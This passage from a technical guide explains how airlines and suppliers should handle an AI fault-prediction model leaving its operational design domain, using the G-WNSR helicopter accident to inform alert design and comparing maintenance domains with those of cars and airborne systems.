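The even spread also needs planning. On the day the credit starts, every aircraft has had a check within the last 500 flights. If the airline extends all the due dates to 1,500, the whole fleet will be past the old limit after another 500 flights. An exit at that moment would put all 60 aircraft in the queue for 12 days, or 72 flights. Planners can avoid this by bringing some checks forward in the first cycle.

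Staggering the software update would help even more. The FAA requires operators to have a procedure for analysing how changes to the monitored fleet may affect their authorisation. In the example, the airline should find from this analysis that the ODD excludes version 5.3. It could then try the update on two or three aircraft and install it on the others just after their valve checks. Each aircraft would leave the domain with no flights since its last check, so none would be overdue.

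### Decisions already taken

Restoring the old checks protects future flights, but planners may already have acted on bad scores. The CAMO should find the last flight on which the inputs were known to be valid and review every decision since then, including cases where nobody acted because the model raised no alert.

Suppose ten aircraft received the wrong recorder software 40 days before anyone noticed. Each has made 240 flights since then, so their last valid scores expired 140 flights ago. About seven of the ten will have flown more than 500 times since their last check. Mechanics should check those seven before the rest of any backlog. At the usual five checks a day, this takes two days. The other three are still within the original interval.

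The review has to trace valves as well as aircraft, because a mechanic may have moved a valve with a low score to another aircraft or returned it to the store as serviceable. The FAA recommends configuration control where parts can move between monitored and unmonitored fleets. Planners should also look for faults that technicians dismissed because of a healthy score, repairs they deferred under the minimum equipment list, and interval extensions that relied on the fleet's combined data. An extension affects all the aircraft it covers, even those whose own data were good.

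If the original recordings still contain the necessary detail, the supplier can correct the processing and run the model again. This can fix a wrong unit or serial number, but it can't recover pressure oscillations that the recorder averaged out. In either case, the airline needs the data behind each decision, because the FAA requires operators to keep health data used for airworthiness determinations available for its inspectors and accident investigators.

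The review may also reveal faults the model missed or alerts the workshop could not confirm. Larger US operators can handle these through the continuing analysis and surveillance system that the rules already require. The FAA asks operators without one to have a way to report both kinds of error to the manufacturer and the authority. The supplier should keep labels from the suspect period out of any new training set until the workshop has confirmed them.

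### Finding the cause and assigning the work

A short exit from the operational design domain needs no formal return process. If a hot week ends and the valve's other values are still within limits, the model can score the valve again. The team should first require several consecutive usable flights, perhaps 12, so that the due date does not jump back and forth with the weather.

After a longer exit, someone must be responsible for each step. The IMRBPB paper records two proposals for dividing this responsibility. Under Airbus's, the manufacturer identifies the components, parameters and alert criteria, and the airline's national authority approves the methods used on the ground. Under Boeing's, the manufacturer is responsible for the data until they leave the aircraft, and the airline is responsible for transmission and processing after that. The industry group that submitted the paper considered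 the proposals compatible but too detailed to include, so on this point the final text states only that the on-aircraft features need certification. The FAA allows an operator to contract out the monitoring, but the operator remains responsible for it.

A division of work consistent with these positions would be:

| Step | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old checks | CAMO | Every affected valve has a date for its check |
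| Find the cause | Supplier, with the CAMO and workshop | Engineers can reproduce the exit |
| Collect new data | CAMO and workshop | The data meet the original quality requirements |
| Retrain the model or revise the ODD | Supplier | The new version passes tests on unused data |
| Run the model in shadow | CAMO, with the supplier | Engineers have explained every unexpected result |
| Approve the renewed credit | Authority | The maintenance programme includes the longer interval again |
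| Continue the safety assessment | CAMO, supplier and manufacturer | Regular reviews against fixed thresholds |

How much of this the team needs depends on the cause. If a data link is broken, the team needs to repair and test it but doesn't need a new model. Sensor noise is aleatoric uncertainty, which EASA says more training data cannot remove, so replacing the sensor will help more than retraining. If the cause is a new route or a new seal, there is a gap in the evidence.

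According to Kaakai and colleagues, an outlier that should have been inside the domain results from a wrong requirement, poor data collection or something nobody knew when the team wrote the ODD. The developers then update the domains of both the model and the constituent. Frequent exits from the domain are a reason to collect evidence for a wider one, but they don't show that the model works outside the current domain.

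For software 5.3, the team can start by feeding the same sensor signals to two recorders on a test bench, one running version 5.2 and the other 5.3. These should include signals from worn and blocked valves. If the recordings match within a tolerance set beforehand, the evidence from earlier faults still applies and the team can add 5.3 to the ODD without retraining. This might take a few weeks.

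If the recordings differ, the model may need new examples, which accumulate slowly. At 30 faulty valves a year, the fleet would supply about 15 in six months. Even if the model detected all 15, its miss rate could still be as high as 18%, and any faults used to train the model could not also be used to test it. Rig tests and reprocessed older recordings can help with the training. The fallback also gives the airline some data, because mechanics carry out 526 valve checks a year instead of 175.

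### Shadow running and approval

In shadow running, the model scores every flight but the aircraft keep their 500-flight checks. Planners may respond to an alert by inspecting a valve early, but a low score must not delay any maintenance. Mechanics should not see the scores before a check, because a score that suggests a healthy valve could influence what they find.

EASA asks for this kind of overlap period when an AI-based system enters service in aviation training. For maintenance, EASA asks only, in the same list, that new equipment be qualified and calibrated. Shadow running in maintenance is therefore borrowed from aviation training, but it is still sensible.

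A three-month shadow period would produce about 65,000 valve scores and 130 checks, seven or eight of which would find a faulty valve. That is enough data to measure false alerts, missing data and the behaviour of the domain monitor, but far too little to establish the miss rate. Even if the model detected seven faults out of seven, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 35%. Approval therefore has to rest on the earlier tests, with the shadow period used to check that nothing goes wrong in daily use.

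Under FAA rules, an operator gives at least 90 days' notice before it first uses health monitoring for credit. An airline that needs a new authorisation could use those 90 days for shadow running. For European design organisations, EASA expects that changes to approved AI-related designs may need new classification criteria. Until these exist, the supplier should ask the authority early whether adding a software version to the ODD counts as a minor correction or a change that needs new approval.

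The airline should restore the credit gradually. After months on the old checks, the fleet is again bunched between 0 and 500 flights, as it was on the first day. Starting with an interval of 1,000 flights and spreading the due dates avoids recreating the largest backlog.

### Continuous safety assessment

EASA expects the safety assessment to continue for as long as the system is in use. Under objective SA-02, the applicant should identify the data to record. Under SA-03, it should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before service begins. Under provision ORG-03, the organisation should then monitor events in service and resolve any problems. Repeating the original analysis with service data can show whether safety margins are eroding. EASA has yet to develop specific guidance on SA-03 for fields outside airworthiness certification, so a CAMO has to propose its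 own thresholds.

The number of missed faults is slow to show that a model's performance has worsened. Suppose the credit assumes a miss rate of 5% and the fleet has 30 faulty valves a year. The team might investigate after five misses in a year, which would happen in only 1.6% of years if the assumed rate were correct. But even if the true miss rate doubled to 10%, the fleet would reach five misses in only about 18% of years. The team should therefore also set thresholds for indicators it can measure sooner, such as the share of flights outside the ODD, the amount of missing data and the proportion of alerts that the workshop confirms.

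Another option is to keep the 500-flight check on a random tenth of the valves. For 12 valves, this adds about 35 checks a year. It gives the team a small number of outcomes each year that do not depend on the model's alerts, and it keeps mechanics in practice at the check they would need if the model became unavailable again.

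## Telling maintenance staff that the model is outside its domain

A fallback protects the aircraft only if the people who must carry it out know that it applies. In 2016, a helicopter's monitoring system recorded clear signs of a failing part the day before an accident. The engineer who released the helicopter that night saw a graph of those signs but could not interpret it. That system used fixed limits and was working within its intended conditions, but an alert that a model is outside its domain has to reach people the same way, on a screen that someone reads during a busy shift.

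### The missed warning on G-WNSR

The helicopter, a Sikorsky S-92A registered G-WNSR, carried workers between North Sea gas platforms. On 28 December 2016, a bearing in its tail-rotor controls failed during landing. The crew lost yaw control about four feet above the deck, and the helicopter turned 187 degrees before stopping near the edge. None of the 11 people on board was injured. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) later established who had seen the warning and when. According to its *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), HUMS first detected the problem four flying hours before the bearing failed.

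On the evening of 27 December, a licensed engineer in Aberdeen downloaded the day's data. The main software showed every component in green. It did not include the check on the tail gearbox bearings, which engineers ran in a separate tool that drew a graph but raised no alert. The limit on that graph was 1.75, and the highest reading was just over 17. The tool had stretched the vertical axis to fit this reading, so the red limit line was near the bottom instead of near the top as usual. The horizontal axis covered 82 days, so the two largest readings, both from the last hour, fell within about 0.05% of the width and were hardly visible.

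The engineer suspected that a reading had exceeded the limit and asked a colleague for help. Both tried to zoom in and failed. In the main software, dragging the mouse to the right, up or down, zoomed in, but in the separate tool dragging upwards zoomed out. The engineers decided the software probably had a fault. The first engineer still felt uneasy and made a mental note to tell the supervisor, but then went to check the work on the helicopter and forgot. The AAIB thinks distress over an attempted break-in at the engineer's garage earlier that evening may have contributed.

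The engineer returned to the computer at about 23:45, completed the paperwork and released the helicopter. On the first leg the next morning, nine of the 12 readings were above the limit, but the crew could not see them. The operator's support team in Norway found the previous day's high readings in its routine morning review and phoned Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident.

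Afterwards the operator added the missing bearing check to its written procedure, although engineers had already been doing it. It also required a second licensed engineer to review the data before release. The manufacturer moved operators to newer software that lists every exceeded limit on its first page. The software change addresses what went wrong most directly. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see the same misleading graph, and the AAIB found that the two engineers had reinforced each other's belief in a software fault.

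### Who needs to know, and by when

The design of an alert should start from the decision it has to change. If a mechanic needs two days to carry out a check, an alert that arrives one day before the deadline is useless, however clear it is. For a domain exit, four groups of people usually have something to do:

| Who | When they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Line engineer, who works on the aircraft between flights | Before using a score to release the aircraft or dismiss a fault message | Inspect the part, download missing recordings, confirm the software version |
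| Maintenance control, the airline's desk for unplanned work | During the same shift | Find a mechanic and a test set, or hold the aircraft |
| CAMO planner | Before changing any due date, and early enough to arrange the fallback | Restore the old interval and stop further extensions |
| Model owner, at the supplier or the airline | Within a day or so, sooner if the exit affects several aircraft | Find the cause and look for the same problem elsewhere |

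The reason the model is outside its domain determines whom to alert first. If a recording is missing, the alert should go to the line engineer, because only someone at the aircraft can download it. An alert about a gradual change in the airline's routes should go to the CAMO and the model owner, because a line engineer can do nothing about the change.

The time available varies enormously. In the invented bleed-air valve example, the airline has about 40 flights to spare after a fleet-wide exit, or six to seven days, so the planner can deal with the alert the next morning. On G-WNSR, the next morning was too late. If a part gives w hours of warning and engineers download the data every d hours, with w less than d, the chance that a download takes place before the failure is

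w / d,

assuming that the first sign is equally likely at any point between downloads. With four hours of warning, the operator's own maximum of five flying hours between downloads gives a chance of 80%. The 25 hours that UK guidance allowed gives 16%. Two earlier helicopter accidents that the AAIB cites had similar warning times, of 4.75 and 4.62 flying hours. Someone also has to read the data and stop the aircraft within that time, so the true chance of preventing the failure is lower.

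### Four states that must stay separate

A maintenance display needs at least four states. For the valve, they could be:

| State | Meaning | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| No fault predicted | The score is valid and low for the next 100 flights | Keeps the 1,500-flight interval |
| Fault predicted | The score is high enough for an alert | Arranges an inspection |
| No valid prediction | The system normally covers this valve, but nobody may rely on its current score | Applies the fallback by its deadline |
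| Not monitored | The system does not cover this valve at all | Keeps the 500-flight check |

"No fault predicted" is a more accurate label for the first state than "healthy", which many displays would use. The model does not cover loose clamps, so a valve with one could still have a valid low score.

The most dangerous design shows a valve outside the domain as green or blank. Planners see green on most valves and have learned that it means no action is needed. A blank has nearly the same effect, because people look for alerts and do not notice a missing score. In both cases, the valve stays on the longer interval with no evidence to support it.

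In the earlier valve example, about 30 of 526 checks, or 5.7%, find a faulty valve. Suppose the model misses 9.5% of faulty valves, the highest rate compatible with its test result, and raises few false alarms. Then about 0.6% of valves with a valid low score are faulty. For a valve without a valid score, the planner has only the original 5.7%, so a green display would understate the risk about tenfold.

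An old score can mislead in the same way if it stays on the screen after the valve leaves the domain. The display should always show which flight produced the score, and stop showing green once the score is too old to support the interval. But if the model predicted a fault before the valve left the domain, that alert should stay open until a mechanic has inspected the valve.

One good feature of the tool for G-WNSR's gearbox was that, after certain maintenance on the tail gearbox, it displayed "Insufficient Data" until it had the 200 new readings it needed to set a limit. At 12 readings a leg, as on the morning of the accident, this would take about 17 legs. Pilots could shorten the wait by starting recordings themselves, so the operator could act on the message.

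A "no valid prediction" message should also give the reason, because the reason determines what staff do first. Under EASA's objective HF-06, a system should be able to determine whether it is not functioning, is producing inappropriate output, or could function but has unreliable inputs. In the valve example, a failed server is a job for the IT department, an unapproved software version for the CAMO, and a broken pressure sensor for a mechanic. EASA wrote this objective for Level 2B systems, which share tasks flexibly with a person, but distinguishing between these problems is just as useful for a simple prediction.

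### What the alert should contain

Two of EASA's objectives directly concern domain alerts. Under EXP-18, users' training and instructions should include procedures for handling the results of ODD and confidence monitoring. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA names the maintenance engineer among the people who need such explanations.

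These objectives may not apply to every fault-prediction model. EASA sees no need for new human-factors guidance at Level 1A, which includes models that only display a probability, and refers designers to existing guidance on interfaces. The guidance it describes covers flight decks and air traffic control, but not maintenance. An airline that wants maintenance credit should ask its supplier to meet both objectives even if they don't apply, because a planner who lengthens an interval based on a displayed probability relies on the model as much as one who follows a recommendation.

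Here is what an alert for one valve could contain, with invented details:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Part | Left bleed valve, serial number 0412, aircraft 17 |
| State | No valid prediction |
| Limit crossed | Recorder software is 5.3; the ODD permits 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Since | First flight outside the ODD: 8,215. Last valid score: flight 8,211 |
| Outputs affected | All scores from flight 8,215 onwards, and the 1,500-flight interval |
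| Action and deadline | Functional check by flight 8,311 |
| Responsible | CAMO planner; maintenance control outside office hours |

The alert gives two flight numbers. One is flight 8,215, when the valve left the domain, and the CAMO has to review decisions based on any score since then. The other is flight 8,211, from which the deadline runs because the next three flights were inside the domain but had no usable climb. The monitor detects the exit on a later flight, which could be days afterwards.

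Under EXP-13, the amount of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise. A line engineer with 40 minutes before departure needs the part, the state and the action. A CAMO planner also needs the list of affected decisions, and the model owner needs the raw data. Users should be able to get further explanation on request (EXP-16), so the first screen can stay short.

Objective EXP-17 also requires the explanation to be valid. Unusually steady pressure readings, for example, could come from old recorder software or from a failing sensor. The alert should report the low variation and list both as possible causes. If it states that the software is out of date, the engineer may update the recorder and leave a failing sensor in place.

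### Acknowledgement, escalation and handover

When someone acknowledges an alert, the system should record that they have seen it but keep the valve in the "no valid prediction" state. The planner then accepts responsibility for the fallback in a separate step. The alert closes only when a mechanic has completed the check or the model owner has confirmed that the score is valid again. If one click did all of this, a planner could clear the alert without arranging the fallback.

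The engineer on G-WNSR intended to report the strange graph but had only memory to rely on. The AAIB describes this as a common failure and mentions a note or phone alert as a better reminder. Maintenance software can do more by adding an open item to the aircraft's work package, which the certifying engineer must resolve or formally defer before signing the release. On G-WNSR, such software would have shown the engineer the open item at 23:45.

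The escalation procedure should also tell engineers to phone for help when they can't interpret a display, and name the person who answers at night. G-WNSR's operator had HUMS specialists available at all hours, and its procedure was to contact the base in Norway if the system generated an alert. The separate tool generated no alerts, so the engineers had an unexplained graph and no instruction to call.

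If nobody accepts an alert, it should escalate automatically, based on the time left. For the valve, the system could notify maintenance control after one working day. Two days or 12 flights before the deadline, it could notify whoever has the authority to hold the aircraft. For a helicopter gearbox with four hours of warning, the alert needs to go to that person immediately.

Shift handovers often focus on unfinished work. G-WNSR had none, so there was no handover discussion. The AAIB thinks going through the helicopter's condition step by step would probably have reminded the engineer. The handover list should include every open alert, even on aircraft that are ready to fly, and the incoming shift should accept each one by name.

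### The entry in the technical record

The technical record should contain the same facts as the alert, plus the versions of the model and the ODD, the names of the people who acted, and the result of the check. Software should copy these details into the record automatically, because EASA lists having to read, remember and re-enter data among the ways poor design leads to mistakes. The entry should appear under both the valve's serial number and the aircraft's registration.

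The wording should distinguish a domain exit from a defect in the valve. If a clerk records "bleed valve unserviceable", the airline's reliability figures will include a failure that never happened, and the supplier might later use that entry as a fault label when training the next model. "Prediction not valid, functional check required" avoids both problems.

In objective EXP-09, EASA also asks for recorded data that can be used afterwards to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with users. For a maintenance display, that means recording what each person saw and when, including the colours and the scale of any graph. The AAIB had to recreate the graph from G-WNSR's original data to show what the engineers had been looking at.

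### Do more alerts only add noise?

Maintenance staff already receive more messages than they can investigate, so a supplier could reasonably object that domain alerts will make them ignore other messages. With 3.6 false flags a day, the rate given earlier, and one real domain exit a week, about 25 of every 26 domain alerts would be false.

The S-92A's history is an example of this pressure. In 2015 the manufacturer raised the bearing limit from 1.75 to 2.5 for users of its new software, because a manufacturing problem, since resolved, had caused many false alerts. G-WNSR's operator still used the old software and the lower limit, and a reading of 17 would have exceeded either. After the accident the manufacturer restored the limit of 1.75 for everyone. Operators of 253 helicopters then inspected their bearings and removed 19 shafts, ten of them because of the HUMS limit. Only one of the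 19 had unusual bearing wear, so at least nine of the ten removed because of the limit did not. That many such removals may be acceptable after a near-disaster, but an airline could not sustain them every month.

The AAIB recommended that regulators require near real-time analysis of vibration data, with information about any exceeded limit available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. According to the AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2026), EASA declined because it and the helicopter manufacturers in its rulemaking group considered such a requirement unjustified and "potentially counterproductive". They argued that landing immediately can itself be dangerous, and that it is very difficult to make a system reliable enough to tell pilots to do so. The AAIB replied that for this reason it had asked only for information on the ground, and rated EASA's response "Not Adequate".

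The AAIB's argument is stronger here, because a false alert on the ground delays a flight but does not force a crew to land on water. EASA's concern still matters for domain alerts, since an alert does harm if it requires more drastic action than its reliability justifies. A domain exit usually justifies a check by a deadline, and the alert should require no more than that.

Most unnecessary alerts repeat the same information. If the airline installs software 5.3 on all 60 aircraft, a system that sends an alert for every valve record will produce 720 alerts a day. The planner needs only one, with a list of the 120 valves and their deadlines. A single hot departure needs no alert, because the ODD allows up to 12 flights between usable records. The display can show that the last valid score is three flights old. The system should alert people only when they have to act, but it should always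 display the valve's state.

The team can measure the remaining workload during shadow running by recording the number of alerts per shift and the share that led to useful action. EASA's guidance on helicopter vibration monitoring sets a precedent. As quoted by the AAIB, the guidance is that sorting out false alerts should not create an unacceptable workload, and that the applicant should assess this workload before the system's controlled introduction into service ends.

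### Testing whether people respond correctly

Fewer alerts may create the opposite problem if staff come to trust the model too much. EASA expects that people will rely on increasingly dependable systems without fully understanding their limits, and will stop looking for other information because they believe the AI "has it covered". It gives no error rates. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that people may also trust a system too little. The engineers in Aberdeen did this when they blamed the software for an accurate graph, with no other evidence that the software was faulty.

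Training alone may not prevent either mistake. The engineer on G-WNSR had completed the course on the monitoring system 15 months earlier but had never seen an exceeded limit in practice. A domain exit could be just as rare for any one planner. The airline should therefore include simulated exits in regular training, using the real screens.

The team should also test the display before relying on it. It could give 20 engineers and planners a normal shift's work with one valve outside the domain, and record whether each applies the fallback in time. Some should see the proposed display and others a version without the separate "no valid prediction" state, so the team can tell whether that state makes a difference. The test should include an interruption between seeing the alert and signing the release.

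A small test can reveal a bad design, but passing it doesn't prove that the design is safe. If all 20 people tested respond correctly to the same display, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. The planning software should therefore automatically restore the old due date when a valve leaves the domain, so that the valve gets its check even if nobody reads the alert.

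## How maintenance domains compare with those of road vehicles and airborne systems

Some automated cars stop by themselves if the driver ignores a request to take over, which is similar to automatically restoring an old due date when nobody has read an alert. The car industry has worked with ODDs for longer than aviation has, and developers of airborne systems have published fuller examples than anyone in maintenance. Much of this work is useful for a fault-prediction model, but the rules for cars depend on someone already being at the controls or the vehicle being able to stop. An airline can rarely count on either when a valve no longer has a valid score.

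### How the car industry writes an ODD

The car industry takes its definition of an ODD from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. An ODD is the set of operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed for. These can include weather, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a truck might be designed to carry parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daylight and on specified roads.

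J3016 has six levels, and Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system can also bring the vehicle to safety by itself, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits. None of these levels fits a fault-prediction model. SAE International leaves out systems that only inform, alert or warn a driver, and a model that shows a planner a failure probability does the same kind of job. A model with maintenance credit goes further, because mechanics skip a check based on its output, but J3016 has no level for that either.

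The two industries also use the term ODD differently. Werner and colleagues explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that a car maker's ODD describes the conditions for the whole system, so it corresponds to EASA's OD, not its ODD. A CAMO that receives an ODD from a supplier with a background in cars should ask whether it describes an OD or an ODD in EASA's sense.

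J3016 does not explain how to write an ODD down. In August 2020, the UK's national standards body, BSI (2020), published PAS 1883, the first taxonomy for this purpose. It influenced the international standard ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) rewrites PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard, removes the content that ISO had replaced, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. Anyone with the 2020 edition should now work from ISO 34503 and use the 2025 guide alongside it.

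The definitions may change soon. SAE International last revised J3016 in April 2021, and by the end of October 2025 ISO had marked its technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), for revision.

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Including a heading in a domain definition includes everything listed beneath it, so "rainfall" without a limit includes heavy rain. If the system can handle only light rain, the definition needs a limit, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour.

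The ISO standard also lets one limit depend on another. For example, a vehicle's maximum speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include time, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. Werner and colleagues' aviation table cannot express either kind of rule. A maintenance team that needs one, such as the rule on old valves and hot days in the invented bleed-air valve example, should also consult the original ISO standard.

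Software needs a stricter format than a table written for people. ASAM (2025), a car-industry standards association, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. Developers can use it to write an ODD as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios, and to convert between these formats. It can also describe the conditions a vehicle is operating in at a given moment, so that software can compare them with the ODD.

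### What happens when a car leaves its ODD

In J3016, the fallback is what the user or the system does after a relevant failure or when the vehicle leaves the ODD. At Level 3, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then resumes driving or stops the vehicle. If "several" means five, a car at 70 km/h travels about 97 metres in that time.

At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might turn on its hazard lights, park on the hard shoulder and call for help. Depending on the failure, it might instead stop in its lane or drive back to its depot.

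A Level 3 car that meets a crash scene it cannot handle does not always have to stop, because the user can take over and drive around it. The 500-flight check in the valve example is more like this takeover than a minimal risk condition, because mechanics resume a task that people used to do and the aircraft stays in service. Grounding the aircraft is the nearest equivalent to stopping the car.

A brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. SAE gives the example of a car that needs visible lane markings. The car follows a digital map or the vehicle in front when the markings fade for a short stretch, and prompts the user to take over if they disappear for longer. The valve's rule allowing up to 12 flights between usable records likewise keeps a short gap in the records from counting as an exit from the ODD.

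ISO adds that the system should forecast an approaching boundary early enough to leave time for a response. Besides stopping or handing over control, the vehicle can switch to a degraded mode.

### Two airborne domains

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, studied visual landing guidance in a project that ended in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) summarises that project and describes a second one on detecting other aircraft with a camera. In both projects, a neural network interprets images, and the teams examined how to combine it with runtime monitoring and filters that track an object over time.

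The domain for visual landing guidance has to describe what the camera will see: the runway and its markings, the distance and angle of the approach, and the light and weather. It also has to cover properties of the image itself. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur among the parameters for optical sensors in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Many of the same image limits apply to a maintenance model that looks for dents in photographs, but none apply to a model that reads valve pressures.

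The collision-avoidance system that Werner and colleagues studied has a more abstract domain. It works in one class of airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, without adverse weather, terrain or buildings. Both aircraft must be aeroplanes that broadcast their position, and each may fly at up to 600 knots. The domain allows at most 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 75 within the minimum radio range of 20 nautical miles.

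The networks have smaller domains than the system as a whole. One advises pilots to climb or descend and the other to turn, and each handles one other aircraft at a time. Conventional software resolves conflicts between several aircraft, so only the system's domain needs to limit traffic density. The ODD for the climb-or-descend network has 16 entries, none of them environmental. Most describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, or what the pilot's aircraft must be able to do, such as climb at 2,000 feet per minute or more.

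The limits also fit together. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 600 knots each close at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles a minute. The networks look 60 seconds ahead, which requires a range of

1,200 NM/h × 1/60 h = 20 NM ≈ 121,500 ft.

This matches the minimum radio range, and the ODD for the turning network has a maximum distance of 122,000 feet. If someone later wants to look 90 seconds ahead, a reviewer can see at once that a radio range of 20 nautical miles is too short.

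In the MLEAP project's shorter ODD for the same task, the time limit is 101 seconds and the maximum distance is 185,318 feet, about 52% farther. The list has no units. Werner and colleagues give its speed limit as 1,200 feet per minute, but that is about 12 knots, too slow for any aeroplane to fly. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per second, which gives 711 knots. A maintenance specification can contain the same mistake, for example if one column counts valve age in flight hours and another in flights.

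### Does aviation need a data-centric approach?

Kaakai and colleagues argue that road-vehicle engineers develop ODDs from scenarios, whereas aviation engineers should start from the data a model can receive in operation. Developers cannot determine from a description of traffic situations which records belong in the domain.

Kaakai and colleagues also give four reasons why aviation cannot directly apply the car industry's guidance. Regulators work differently, a new standard must be compatible with aviation rules, the assurance requirements are stricter, and engineers already have established safety assessment methods. These are good reasons for a separate aviation standard, but they have little to do with whether an ODD should start from scenarios or data. Kaakai and colleagues left a detailed comparison with cars and other fields to future work.

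Maintenance domains also differ less from those of road vehicles than they first seem to. J3016's definition of an ODD refers to operating conditions, not scenarios. ISO treats the two separately, with the ODD containing the permitted conditions and a scenario adding events and the behaviour of other road users. Developers derive tests from the ODD and check how much of it those tests cover.

Road-vehicle engineers also use data. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, they can use OpenODD to calculate statistically how often a vehicle is exposed to certain conditions. Others divide a large ODD into small parts, each with its own limits and validation tests. Kaakai and colleagues consider this the approach closest to their own. They also expect their data categories to be useful outside aviation.

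A better reason to treat maintenance differently is that a fault prediction does not by itself change later sensor readings. When an automated car brakes, the driver behind reacts, which changes what the car's cameras record next. A recording from another car cannot show what would have happened if the automated car had been driving, so engineers need scenarios, often in simulation. A valve's pressure on the next flight is the same whatever score the model gives it, so a team can run a new model on last year's flights and see what it would have predicted. This method fails only when someone acts on a prediction, for example by removing the valve.

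Collision avoidance resembles driving in that the pilot's actions, such as climbing, change the encounter. The case for starting from data is therefore strong for maintenance but weaker for some airborne systems. Scenarios are still useful in maintenance for testing how the organisation responds to changes, such as when the airline leases an aircraft or a supplier updates the recorder software.

A purely data-based comparison can also treat ODDs with different parameters as similar. Christensen and colleagues define two ODDs as similar if they can generate the same set of outputs, ignoring sets of inputs with zero volume. In their example, one ODD has two parameters, both at least 0 and adding up to at most 2, and the output is their sum. The other has a single parameter between 0 and 2, which is also the output. Both can produce every value from 0 to 2, so they count as similar.

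If a fault-prediction model could produce any probability from 0 to 1, both for valves at modifications 1 and 2 and when the team adds modification 0, the two ODDs would count as similar under Christensen and colleagues' definition, even though the model has too little evidence for modification 0. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not account for what the parameters mean, how often each output occurs or how important it is for safety. A maintenance team needs all three to decide whether it can reuse someone else's domain.

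### The three kinds of domain compared

| | Road vehicle | Airborne system | Maintenance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the domain limits | A place, its weather and its traffic | A flight condition, such as a view of the runway or the positions of two aircraft | A component's configuration and history, and the data about it |
| How soon someone must notice an exit | Within seconds, ideally before it happens | Usually within seconds | Within a few flying hours for some parts, a week or more for others |
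| Who takes over | The driver at Level 3, the system at Level 4 | The pilot or conventional software | The CAMO planner and mechanics |
| Safe state | A stopped vehicle | Controlled flight until landing | A valid inspection, or an aircraft on the ground until it has one |
| Evidence about failures | Staged and simulated traffic situations | Simulated flights and encounters | A few real faults, with some help from test rigs |

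Cars and aircraft can usually re-enter their domains by moving. A car whose ODD excludes heavy rain re-enters it by driving out of the rain, and an aircraft whose ODD starts at 10,000 feet re-enters it by climbing above that altitude. A valve with the wrong seal stays outside its ODD wherever the aircraft flies, and a valve that has been through too many dusty departures returns only after many more flights.

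Maintenance staff usually have much longer to respond. In the valve example, the airline has more than a week to notice a fleet-wide exit, whereas a collision encounter is over within 60 seconds. Some helicopter parts allow much less time, such as the bearing on G-WNSR, which gave only four flying hours of warning.

The longer time available in maintenance does not make the takeover easier. A Level 3 driver is already in the seat and needs no parts or special equipment. The pilot is also at the controls and, under Werner and colleagues' concept of operations, decides whether an advisory is safe before following it. A CAMO planner, however, has to find mechanics, test sets and hangar time, possibly for 40 aircraft at once. The closest role in J3016 is the organisation that dispatches driverless vehicles, rather than the driver, because it checks that each vehicle is ready before it goes into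 service.

A car can remove most of the danger straight away by stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so an airborne system needs a fallback that works until landing, such as a pilot who abandons the approach and climbs away. In maintenance, the aircraft is usually on the ground when the planner learns of the domain exit. Keeping it there prevents an accident but gives no information about the valve, so the aircraft needs an inspection before it can return to normal service. A car that stopped because of fog, by contrast, can continue when the fog clears.

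Failures are rare in all three fields, but developers of cars and collision-avoidance systems can simulate dangerous situations. They can simulate vehicles meeting at a junction thousands of times. In the collision-avoidance example, the networks compress a large table of precalculated advisories, so developers can look up the correct answer for a simulated encounter. They can also correct the networks' errors in operation by storing the cases they get wrong in a smaller table.

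No such table exists for a worn valve, and the airline learns the valve's condition only when someone inspects it. Flights without a fault provide no evidence about the miss rate, so an airline should be wary if a supplier quotes the number of flights in its data the way a car maker might quote test miles.

### What a maintenance team can borrow

The attribute hierarchy transfers well, but the headings need to change. The team could put the aircraft type at the top, followed by the system, the part number and the modification. Under ISO's rule, a heading includes everything below it, so an entry for valve part V1 would also admit the six valves at modification 0. The author therefore has to list the permitted modifications or explicitly exclude modification 0.

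ISO's scenery headings, which cover features such as lane markings and roundabouts, are of little use in maintenance because a valve has nothing equivalent. Replacing these features with airports and hangars would only produce a longer list of things that may not affect the valve. ISO puts the vehicle's internal condition in an informative annex, separate from the main taxonomy, but in maintenance, internal conditions such as age, repairs and sensor versions belong in the main table.

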